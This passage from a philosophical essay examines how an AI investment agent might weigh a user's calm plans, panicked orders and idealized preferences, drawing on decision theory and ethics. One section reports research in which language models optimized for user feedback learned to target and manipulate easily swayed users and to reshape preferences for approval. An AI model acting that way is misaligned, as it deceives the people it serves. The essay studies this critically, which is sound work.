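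The broker makes the investor her pair of offers every week, so she can expect them. She has a reason to settle on one policy, but not a reason to favour calm judgments in particular. An agent that always kept the Sunday limit would cost her $10, and one that never set it would cost her nothing.

### The claim of an earlier self

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's connection to their earlier and later selves is a matter of degree. When the psychological connections are weak, we may regard the later self almost as someone else, and an earlier promise binds less.

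One of his examples resembles the agent's problem. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit great estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age, he asks her to consent. She may feel that her promise was to the young man and that his older self cannot release her from it. But one can also ask why a man of 25 should control what a man of 50 does with his property.

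Parfit's argument does little to weaken the limit the investor set on Sunday, because the investor still has almost the same memories, beliefs and character on Thursday. The argument matters more for the saver if he made his plan decades before the crash and has hardly thought about it since.

Pettigrew builds on Parfit's idea. He treats a person as something like a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self in charge. The present self should use its own beliefs about the odds, but should judge outcomes by a weighted average of what the different selves value:

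U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the value that the first self gives to an outcome, and α₁ is that self's weight. Pettigrew suggests that a self may get more weight if it is closely connected to the present self psychologically, has similar values, or made sacrifices that benefit the present self. The saver's earlier selves made such sacrifices if they went without holidays to fill his pension account. His future selves count too, including the one who will live on the money.

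This approach would count the preferences of Sunday's investor without letting them override those of the investor's other selves. It also leaves the question about risk unanswered, because Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that each self is risk-neutral. He suggests that one might average the selves' attitudes to risk, but he is not sure.

Suppose the investor values every dollar equally, and in Buchak's formula she gives an even chance a weight of 0.4 on Sunday and 0.6 on Thursday. If the agent counts both selves equally, it would use the average, 0.5, and be indifferent between selling her shares and doubling her stake, although she was not indifferent on either day.

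### What the planner could not know

People who are calm often mispredict what they will want when they are not. The economist George Loewenstein called this the *hot-cold empathy gap*. For *The Heat of the Moment*, Dan Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked male students at Berkeley about their sexual choices, on a scale from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". One question was whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they did not know. The average answer was 88 when they were not aroused and 69 when they were. They would probably be aroused in that situation, so the calm answers look like poor predictions. But the experiment had only 35 students and recorded what they said they would do, not what they did. The result also may not apply to investing, although Heimer and colleagues have found a gap between investors' plans and their actual trades.

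The empathy gap can count for or against a plan, depending on what the planner got wrong. If the investor underestimated how strongly she would want to win her money back, she needed a firmer commitment than she made. If the saver underestimated how miserable a crash would make him, he may have accepted more risk than he can bear, since he didn't count that misery among the plan's drawbacks.

A plan may also fail to anticipate some events. Verbeek says that plans resist reconsideration unless new information arrives. That seems the right rule for an agent, but the agent has to decide what counts as new. The investor's 9 per cent loss does not count, because she set her limit with a larger fall in mind. A report that the company has falsified its accounts probably does. The saver losing his job probably would too, but the crash itself would not if he had planned to stay invested through one.

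A user who wants to escape a limit can nearly always find some news to justify doing so. The agent can guard against this by asking her in a calmer moment which events would justify reconsidering the limit. If something happens that she did not list, the agent has to estimate what she would have decided had she known about it, so it is no longer following a judgment she actually made.

### Verdicts given afterwards

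Judging a decision in retrospect avoids some of these problems, because the user then knows what happened and how it felt. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, put this idea into a mathematical framework for AI systems that interact with people over time. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being within several limits, one of which they call *reflective endorsement*:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

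Here τ is the whole path up to a final time T, including the system's actions and the person's changing beliefs and preferences. The person's preferences at time T are θ_T. D measures how dissatisfied she is with the path, judged by those preferences, and it is high if she would then prefer some readily available alternative. The system may use only policies that keep D within the tolerance ε.

On Thursday, the agent would have to predict what the investor will think at time T, and the answer could depend on which date T is. After a refusal, she might be furious on Friday if the shares have jumped, but grateful a year later if the company has failed. Kanwal and Tran choose a single date for simplicity and mention that one could require endorsement over a longer period instead. They offer the framework as a sketch, without experiments, and don't settle how to find out what D is.

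People looking back on a gamble also tend to judge it by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described other people's medical decisions and money gambles to students, along with the results. Although the students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, they rated the thinking as better when the result was good, and were more willing to let that person decide for them. The students Baron and Hershey asked said that results should not affect such ratings.

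An agent that aimed for favourable verdicts could exploit this bias. It could, for example, take a bet with a 95 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 5 per cent chance of losing $3,000. The bet loses $55 on average, but the user will be pleased 19 times out of 20. Asking for the verdict before the result is known would remove the effect of luck. The agent could ask the investor on Thursday night, for instance, when she is calmer but the shares have not yet moved.

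Pettigrew has a more basic objection to choosing something because "I'll be glad I did it". He imagines choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel, knowing that he will get so caught up in either that he will be glad he chose it. His later approval therefore cannot settle which to read, and relying on it would ignore that he would much rather read the romance now. Someone can also expect to regret either choice. A novelist knows that writing her book will raise her standards until she wishes she had not written it, but that if she does not write it, she will wish she had. The investor, like the reader, might approve of the agent either way, because she might come to love trading if the agent doubles her stake and to value prudence if it does not.

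### Approval that an assistant can produce

An agent scored on user approval has a reason to change the preferences that approval depends on, if it can. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) explains a similar problem that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have raised for government policy, which is that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it altered their values. An investment agent might win approval by gradually teaching a cautious user to enjoy risk, even if she would have endorsed none of its decisions at the start.

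Carroll and colleagues (2024) analyse this incentive formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual mathematical model of an AI agent's decisions scores each step with a fixed reward function. They instead let the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the agent does, so the same step can score well by her old preferences and badly by her new ones. They show that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence in such cases. They also compare eight definitions of serving a person whose preferences change. Each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be practical. One of the strictest allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every version of the person's preferences. As Kanwal and Tran point out, doing nothing always passes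 that test, so the agent would probably often do nothing.

Later experiments showed that language models can learn to manipulate people for approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with the rest. The ratings were immediate, so the experiments did not test an agent scored on ratings given weeks later. A delay would give users time to notice the manipulation, but it would also give the agent longer to change what they want.

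Kanwal and Tran propose a separate limit on influence, which caps how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences away from where they would have gone under some baseline policy. What counts as influence depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an agent that silently carries out orders, reminding the investor on Thursday of her own limit could count as influence. If it is a good human adviser, who would also have reminded her, the agent's reminder doesn't count toward the cap.

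## The case for following what the user would want on full reflection

The investor set her Sunday limit calmly, but she may have misunderstood what it did. She told her agent to sell if the shares fell 10 per cent, and she may have assumed that she could never lose more than $1,000. If the company announces terrible results overnight, the shares may open 40 per cent down, and the agent will sell at that price. Had she known this, she might have bought fewer shares. An agent that follows idealized preferences tries to do what she would want if she knew such facts, even if she has never said it.

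### Four versions of the ideal

Philosophers and economists developed this idea as an account of what is good for a person. They disagree about which changes to imagine in the person before asking what she would want.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt tested desires by *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this process, a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant facts, as far as the evidence available at the time can supply them, at moments when they could affect the desire. Nobody may praise, scold or reward the person, or put them in a special mood. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Suppose the saver dreads shares because his grandfather lost everything in a single company. If the dread would fade as he pictured how a broad spread of companies has performed over many decades, it is irrational in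 Brandt's sense. Brandt defers to the result because people want their desires to fit the facts, so someone who learns that a desire would not survive has grounds to discount it.

In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that someone's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's best-known example, Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves milk, without realizing that he is dehydrated and would digest it badly. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton thought a person's good must be able to attract him, at least if he were rational and aware, because otherwise it would be alien to him. The fully informed self's wishes can meet that condition because they come from the same person's motives.

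In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished *manifest* preferences, which show in behaviour, from *true* ones. A person's true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi listed strong emotion among the things that can distort manifest preferences, so his account applies directly to the frightened saver. He held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for him, and that a preference is irrational only if it conflicts with something the same person wants more deeply.

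*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies this idea to AI. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B, so handing him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI start from the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind, meaning what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The AI would act where those wishes agree.

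An agent serving one investor could use Yudkowsky's idea of "the people we wished we were" without needing the rest of humanity to agree with her. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. An investor who hopes to stop chasing her losses might likewise want her agent to discount that urge. Yudkowsky argues that people should care about the result because the extrapolation starts from everything they already care about, including their views on morality. He offered the proposal as a starting point that could rewrite itself, and said he might scrap it within a year.

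### What full information does to a risk preference

The argument is harder to make than the example of Fred's boxes suggests. If fully informed, Fred would know where the diamond is, and an investor would know Friday's share price. She would then double her stake or sell it without running any risk, so her attitude to risk would make no difference.

Her agent doesn't know Friday's price, so the ideal investor is useful to it only if she knows the odds and what each result would be like for her, but not which result will happen. This knowledge would correct her beliefs and might also change her attitude to risk, though that isn't guaranteed.

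The saver's reflective preference depends heavily on which account we use. On Harsanyi's, we set aside his panic before asking what he wants, and he may then want to keep all his shares. On Brandt's, he pictures the crash again and again, which could end his fear or convince him that he cannot live with such losses. Railton's adviser would know that the actual saver is likely to sell everything if prices fall further, so the adviser might want him to sell half now, even though a calmer person should sell nothing.

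### Correcting choices with prospect theory

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed a way to calculate a person's idealized preferences. Their method suits a professional who must choose for a client, such as a doctor whose unconscious patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. It assumes that people choose roughly as prospect theory describes but ought to maximize expected utility. The doctor estimates how much probability weighting and loss aversion shaped the patient's answers, corrects for both, and uses the resulting utilities to choose a treatment.

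Suppose a woman says that $4,200 for certain is as good to her as an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. Let the utility of nothing be 0 and that of $10,000 be 1. The usual method and the corrected one then give different utilities for $4,200:

usual: u($4,200) = 0.5

corrected: u($4,200) = w(0.5) ≈ 0.42

On the usual reading, 42 per cent of the money gives her half the utility, so the bend in her utility curve explains her caution. The correction lowers that half to 42 per cent. If her other answers also make utility proportional to money, all her caution came from probability weighting, and the correction removes it. An agent using the corrected utilities would turn down a sure $4,900 and gamble for her, although she would have accepted $4,300. Thoma (2026) objects in *The precision fallacy* that such corrections impose risk neutrality on people.

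The evidence for the method comes from comparing two standard ways of measuring utility. In one, people state the guaranteed sum they consider as good as a gamble. In the other, they state the probability that would make a gamble as good as a guaranteed sum. Under expected utility theory, both should give the same utilities, but the results differ systematically. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the correction removed the difference. This is good evidence that the correction removes an effect of how the questions are asked, but it doesn't show whether the woman would endorse the gamble her agent now takes for her.

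Nor does the correction settle what to do about Thursday's order. If we remove loss aversion and probability weighting from Tversky and Kahneman's formula but keep the median curve, the investor's options have these values:

| Reference point | Sell | Double the stake |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −398 | −366 |
| $9,100 | 0 | 0 |

She still prefers to double if she measures gains and losses from $10,000, but she is indifferent if she measures them from $9,100, because the remaining curve bends at the reference point. The agent would have to choose a reference point for her or use her total wealth instead. If each extra dollar of wealth matters less to her than the one before, she should sell, since doubling gives her the same average payoff with more risk.

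Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend using the corrected utilities only when the professional cannot discuss the inconsistencies with the client. The investor's agent usually can discuss them with her, so by this standard it should use the corrected utilities only when it cannot reach her, such as when the market moves while she is asleep.

### Is there a purified preference to find?

Economists call this kind of reconstruction *preference purification*. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that it treats people as if a perfectly consistent chooser, the "inner rational agent", were trapped inside a shell of psychological faults. Sugden rejects this idea, and he and his coauthors explain why removing the faults need not reveal such a chooser.

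In one thought experiment, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, but with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If nothing he knows settles whether health or enjoyment matters more, he can take the more prominent one, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. His choices can then vary with the display even though his reasoning is perfect.

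The same doubt applies to probability weighting. Infante and colleagues ask what mistake it involves. If you tell someone he has a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize and then ask him what the chance is, he will presumably say 1 per cent. He hasn't misjudged the odds, and neither has the saver who gives a small chance of ruin extra weight.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, left a record of what reflection did to his own risk preferences. He considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

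| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2.5 million, otherwise nothing |

Savage's first inclination was to take the safer option in choice 1 and the riskier one in choice 2. Many people agree with him, but expected utility theory does not allow the combination. If nothing has a utility of 0, preferring the certain $500,000 means that

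0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million)

and the same inequality makes the safer option better in choice 2.

To resolve the conflict, Savage imagined a draw from 100 tickets. In each choice, the two options differ only if one of eleven particular tickets is drawn, so he asked himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he switched to the safer option in choice 2 and concluded that he had corrected an error.

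Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had added a third choice and let it decide the other two. He evidently felt more confident about the third, but nothing shows that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Reflection made him more cautious, but he would have been just as consistent if he had kept his answer to choice 2 and gambled in choice 1 as well.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questioned their critique, arguing that we can sometimes tell what a person would prefer without assuming an inner chooser exists. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that the fruit would serve him better.

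Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. If we asked Joe which setting shows his true self, his answer could depend on where he was at the time. The investor's answer could also change, since she may say on Sunday that the market makes her reckless and on Thursday that Sundays make her timid.

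Hausman's approach works better when one option is plainly worse by the person's own standards. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if it buys the same energy on a more expensive tariff. An agent can similarly move the saver to an identical fund with lower fees, but this doesn't change how much risk he takes.

Thoma suggests a reading of purification that doesn't rely on the inner agent. Purified preferences may be the ones a person's desires and commitments support, whether or not he has formed them yet. But his desires and commitments may support more than one set of preferences. Thoma gives the example of choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one with a long commute. Someone may care about both space and time without having an exact trade-off between them. To be consistent, he would have to settle on one flat and stick to it, but nothing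 about him determines which, so an outsider who "corrects" his choice may not be fixing a mistake.

Bleichrodt and colleagues conceded that the existence of true preferences is controversial, but defended their assumptions as the best available when someone must make a decision using rough data. Infante and colleagues do not object to this more modest use, which they call *regularisation*. A doctor may adjust a patient's answers to fit the doctor's chosen model, as long as nobody claims to have found what the patient really wanted.

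### Two consistent answers to one gamble

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory makes the problem sharper, because it allows people who reason perfectly and agree on all the facts to choose differently. For a gamble whose outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the general formula is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or something better, and so on up to Pₙ. The person starts from the worst outcome, which she is sure to reach, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r. The function r is 0 for an impossible improvement and 1 for a certain one, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

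Suppose the two diners, Nate and Kate, both assign 100 units of utility to dinner at the fashionable restaurant, 40 to dinner at the dull one and 0 to no dinner. If they try the fashionable restaurant, each has an even chance of getting a table and will go hungry otherwise.

Nate, r(p) = p: 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50

Kate, r(p) = p²: 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25

Nate should gamble, because 50 is more than the sure 40, while Kate should book the dull restaurant. More information would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the odds and about how good each dinner would be. On Buchak's view both are rational, since people may reasonably differ over how much a good chance of the best outcome makes up for the risk of the worst. An agent that "corrected" Kate's weighting would only be replacing her attitude to risk with Nate's.

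Kate could also make Savage's original choices and be consistent by Buchak's standard, with no error to correct. If $500,000 is worth 100 units to her and $2.5 million is worth 200, she values the options in choice 1 at 100 and 99.01, and those in choice 2 at 1.21 and 2, so she prefers the safer option in choice 1 and the riskier one in choice 2.

Orthodox theorists reply that only r(p) = p is rational. One argument for this comes from Savage's tickets, since it seems odd for a choice to depend on tickets that would pay the same either way. Buchak answers that a guaranteed minimum is a feature of the whole gamble, and that we miss it when we compare the options ticket by ticket. Orthodox theorists also warn that people like Kate may abandon their plans or accept sure losses over a series of choices, which resolute choice is meant to prevent.

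Another orthodox argument is that choosing the option with the higher average tends to give better results in the long run. Suppose Kate faces 100 independent gambles like the one over dinner, and their utilities add up. The total has an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 500. With r(p) = p², she values the series at about 4,700, more than the 4,000 she would get by playing safe each time. So she should gamble every time if she considers the gambles together, although she should refuse any one of them on its own. An agent that makes many small bets for Kate therefore has a good reason to judge them together. The argument is much weaker for a single large decision, such as what the saver does with his pension.

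Even if the orthodox reply succeeds, ideal users may still differ in how willing they are to take risks. As Thoma points out, expected utility theory allows for caution if we infer utilities from people's choices. Kate's choices would then fit a utility of 60 for the dull restaurant, and she would maximize expected utility by booking it. Consistency therefore does not determine how large an agent's risk premium should be.

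### An adviser who is no longer the user

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubted that anyone could be a fully informed adviser. To compare possible lives vividly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But having some experiences makes it impossible to know what others are like. Someone who has lived as a professional gambler, for example, can no longer feel what a first crash is like for a nervous beginner. The adviser might avoid this problem by forgetting each life before starting the next, but it is hard to see how she could then compare them.

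Even if an adviser could reflect fully, she might become very different from the person she advises. A saver who had lived through ruin a hundred times might not mind it, but the actual saver has never been ruined and would be desperate if it happened. Railton can answer that the adviser is choosing for the actual saver and would take his despair into account. But she would still decide how much that despair matters, and Rosati questioned why anyone should defer to a person whom so much knowledge had changed.

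The order in which someone learns the facts may also affect what she ends up wanting. Suppose one version of the investor hears first from people who lost their homes by trading and then from people who grew rich, while another version hears the same stories in the opposite order. They end up with the same facts, but early impressions may have affected how they took in the rest, leaving one of them more cautious. Brandt's repeated exposure might remove the difference. Unless it does, "what she would want if she knew everything" describes more than one preference. Experimenters who show people the same gamble in several frames look for signs of a stable underlying preference, but an agent can't assume that a particular user has one.

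Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, concludes that people cannot forever try to approximate the selves they would become in ideal conditions, and must actively create themselves, often in the here and now. If the investor has not decided how bold a person to be, there may be no answer yet for her agent to estimate, and an agent that acts on a guess makes a decision that she has to make herself.

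Yudkowsky anticipated and named several of these problems. *Spread* is unpredictability in where the extrapolation leads. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when the investor would be angry with her agent whether it doubled her stake or refused. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. She would readily accept a short-distance extrapolation once she heard it, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

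When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down safely. It also needs stronger evidence to steer people towards something than to stop them doing what they will predictably regret. An investment agent built on these principles might hold back an investor's order to double a losing stake, but it would not put her savings into a venture she had never heard of just because a wiser version of her would love it. Delay can be expensive in a market, however, as when prices keep falling while the agent holds back the saver's order to sell.

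### When the agent does the reflecting

The investor can't easily check an agent's claim about what she would want under ideal reflection, whereas an agent that follows her calm judgment can show her what she said on Sunday. If the agent's developer earns a fee on every trade, the agent might conclude that she would, on reflection, want to trade often. A well-meaning developer could mislead her too, perhaps by assuming that any sensible person is risk-neutral. Thoma makes a similar complaint about economists who treat eating unhealthy snacks as a mistake. When people's own attitudes don't settle what they would want, analysts tend to rely on their own values.

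Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too bad at this and too fond of meddling in other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to a wish-granting genie, which he thought would not be helping Fred if it warned him about a deadly wish and then granted it on his orders.

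An agent with access to a brokerage account is much more like the friend. It knows the investor from her messages and trades, and it can easily mistake a firm change of mind for a passing one. Unlike Fred, whose wish was deadly, she can also survive most of the losses the agent might prevent. The friend's rule therefore seems better for ordinary investments. If the agent thinks she has overlooked something, such as the chance that her shares will open far below her limit, it can tell her. If she then changes her order, the agent can follow what she actually wants. If she repeats the order, that is good evidence that the agent's estimate was wrong, or at least that its ideal investor differs from the real one.

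Sometimes the agent cannot ask her. Suppose a regulator announces at three in the morning, while she is asleep, that the company has invented most of its sales. The shares are trading abroad, down 6 per cent and still falling. Her limit does not yet apply and she never planned for fraud, but she has often said that she would not knowingly own shares in a dishonest company. The agent can sell because she would obviously want it to, and explain why when she wakes up.

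## The case for a standard that does not depend on the user's attitude

An agent with a fixed standard of risk would base the investor's stake on her finances and goals, so it would not have to choose between her two orders. Few people would want such an agent for everything. But sometimes an agent does not know how its user feels about risk, and a developer who picks one setting for thousands of strangers never knows how each of them feels about it.

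### Caution on behalf of strangers

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, imagines helping an acquaintance with a sore shoulder. The cause is either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, with equal probability.

| Treatment | If it is a spasm | If it is a pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Relief | Intense pain |
| Ice | Moderate pain | Mild pain |

A man with a hurt shoulder could reasonably choose either ice or heat for himself. But Buchak thinks that if you don't know which risks he would take, you should give him ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely, even if you would use heat on your own shoulder. Her general rule is to assume that a stranger has the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, but to use the person's own attitude if you know it.

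Buchak does not think matters of taste have a default of this kind. If you are buying the man an ice cream, you have a reason to choose chocolate if most people like it. But if a sizeable minority would refuse to risk the heat, the fact that most people would risk it is not a reason to use it.

Buchak does justify treating the two errors so differently, though Clatterbuck and colleagues object that she doesn't. She thinks that people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification than people who miss out on something better, though both are owed one. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor excuse for using heat if it leaves the man in agony, while "it might have been a pulled muscle" is a fairly good excuse for using ice if it leaves him in moderate pain. If you knew he was willing to take the risk, you have a good justification for using heat whatever happens.

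This fits the shoulder case well, but it comes close to assuming what it should prove. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that money a client fails to gain is worth as much as money he loses, so a client with an overcautious adviser also has grounds for complaint. Anyone who gives the loss more weight is already being cautious. Need can also be a reason to gamble. As Thoma reports in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Hecht argues that we may gamble for someone if winning might lift them to a minimally decent life, while Jonker thinks people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution.

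It is unclear whether Buchak's default applies to the investor, because Buchak leaves open whether we must know someone's attitude in general or only towards the choice at hand. If Thursday's order is enough to establish her attitude, the agent should double the stake. If the two orders together leave her attitude unknown, the default favours keeping the limit. The same reasoning favours selling for the saver, if selling everything is within reason. An agent that used the default in this way would obey the more cautious of two orders, even when the user gave it in a panic.

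### What caution costs a saver

Long-term savings are a hard test for the cautious default. In the Charles Schwab figures that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio and $892,028 in the aggressive one. If the conservative portfolio reflects the most cautious reasonable attitude, an agent that used it for every stranger would have left many of them with less than half the money they could have had. The possibility that they might have hated a bad year would be a weak justification for that loss.

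Buchak could reply that nobody reasonable gives up so much over 45 years. She thinks caution can be unreasonable, as when someone never drives anywhere for fear of an accident. But she accepts that there may be no precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes, and where the line falls matters a great deal for savings.

Under US rules on workplace pensions, when an employee has never chosen an investment, the employer gets legal protection for using a fund that sets its mix of shares and bonds by the employee's age. The fund does not have to consider the employee's attitude to risk. The cautious default, a fund that only preserves savings, generally qualifies for this protection for no more than the first 120 days.

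A long horizon does not make shares safe, however. According to The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?*, the economist Paul Samuelson showed that, under certain conditions, investors should keep the same fraction of their money in shares whether they are investing for one month or a hundred. Those conditions do not always hold. For instance, a saver with fifteen years of wages ahead of him can make up for a loss by saving more. But that depends on his finances, and a saver who is about to lose his job may not be able to do the same.

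### Whose decision the agent is making

A rescue service can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) uses this case to argue that the right attitude to risk depends on whose decision we take an agent to be making.

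Suppose a human coordinator faces the choice only once. Responding to the second accident would save 1.5 lives on average, but Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in saving one person for certain instead. She finds this even harder to deny if the chance of saving three is only 34 per cent. The average is then 1.02 lives, so a risk-neutral coordinator would still have to gamble.

Suppose a designer is writing the rule for software that will face the original choice 100 times, with independent results. If the software always picks the first accident, it saves 100 people. If it always picks the second, it saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5 per cent. Over 100 choices, always picking the first accident seems unreasonably cautious.

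The coordinator and the designer do not contradict each other, because the coordinator is making one choice and the designer is making a hundred. But the software can follow only one rule. It should sometimes choose the safer option if it acts for people like the coordinator, but be risk-neutral if it acts for the designer. Thoma calls the question of whom it acts for the *moral proxy problem*. The problem is new in many areas because, as Thoma points out elsewhere, nobody used to control so many of these decisions at once.

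AI designers usually build an agent to maximize the average of some measure of success, which makes it risk-neutral about that measure. They have mostly made this choice without discussing it. Thoma thinks that risk neutrality and deference to users' risk attitudes both have drawbacks. If agents play safe for each user, the total result will almost certainly be worse. If they are risk-neutral, users have to live with choices they would not have made, and companies or governments take over decisions that people used to make for themselves. It also seems unfair to blame a user for a failed gamble that made sense only as one of a hundred such gambles.

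### One bet and a thousand bets

Decision theory might seem to settle which attitude to risk is right for a single choice. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, even though it gains $5 on average. Most of them would gladly accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1 million.

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that someone who maximizes expected utility cannot make both choices if she would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. His proof assumes that utility depends on total wealth and that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before.

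Let one unit be the utility she would lose with her first $100. She refuses the bet, so a gain of $110 is worth less than one unit to her. She would also refuse it if she were $110 richer, so the next $110 is worth less than the $100 just below it. That makes the second $110 worth less than 10/11 of the first. The same applies to every further $110, so no gain, however large, can be worth more than

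1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units

Similar reasoning applies to losses. The first $200 costs her at least two units, and each further $200 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the $200 before it. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least

2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2 units

She must refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

The result depends on the assumption about wealth. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would refuse the small bet only if she had less than $1,100, so the result does not apply to her. It also does not apply to people who measure gains and losses from a reference point. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, with their median estimates, a person refuses the small bet but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $3,000.

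Even when Rabin's result does apply, expected utility theory does not determine which choice she should correct. She could start accepting the small bet or start turning down the chance of $1 million. The second seems absurd, but either change would make her consistent, just as Savage could have resolved his conflict in either direction.

The small bet looks much better to someone who can take it repeatedly:

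| Independent plays | Average total gain | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 50% |
| 100 | $500 | about 31% |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | about 7% |

Samuelson once offered a colleague a favourable bet, which the colleague refused to take once but was willing to take a hundred times. Samuelson thought this was a mistake, since repeating a bet doesn't make it safer. The chance of losing falls, but the amount at stake grows, and in 1,000 plays of the $110 bet a very unlucky person could lose $100,000. Still, the chance of losing more than $5,000 is only about one in 750, so most people with enough savings would probably accept the 1,000 plays.

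An agent that will face many small, independent gambles should consider them together, as with Kate's hundred dinners. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that rational people who choose between whole courses of action will come close to maximizing expected utility, even if they are cautious about single gambles. This is a good argument for a nearly risk-neutral standard when an agent decides, for example, whether to buy a warranty with every appliance.

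### When each user bears one result

Now suppose a developer has 1,000 users, and each will face the $110 bet once. If they all accept, the group has a 93 per cent chance of coming out ahead, but about half of the users will lose $100, and the winners will not pay them back. If you did not know which user you would be, you would face an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. A person who would refuse that bet has no reason to accept it just because 999 other people are taking it.

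Saving lives is different. Suppose the four people in Thoma's example are the only ones the rescue team might save, and you are one of them but don't know which. Your chance of rescue is 25 per cent if the team goes to the first accident and 37.5 per cent if it goes to the second. You should want it to go to the second whatever your attitude to risk, because the only possible outcomes for you are living and dying. Here, a higher expected number of lives saved means a better chance for each person. This is a reason to doubt Thoma's view that the coordinator may choose the safer option in the single case.

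If the 1,000 users pooled their winnings and losses, each would gain $5 on average, with a 7 per cent chance of a loss, usually of only a dollar or two. Insurance reduces risk in much the same way. But pooling would not help if the agent bought everyone the same shares, because they would all win or lose together. A developer therefore cannot treat the savings of 1,000 people in one falling market as separate bets.

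Buchak suggests considering everyone at once but giving more weight to those who end up worse off. Suppose the extra $210 that half the users receive gets a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The bet is then worth −100 + 0.25 × 210, or −$47.50 per user, and the developer should refuse it.

Critics dispute both Buchak's method and the assumption behind it. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* objects that, when results are uncertain, her method can recommend choices that go against the preferences of all the rational people affected. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects her assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. The argument about the four accident victims makes the same assumption, though the assumption seems more natural for people who really might need rescuing.

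### Willingness and capacity in financial advice

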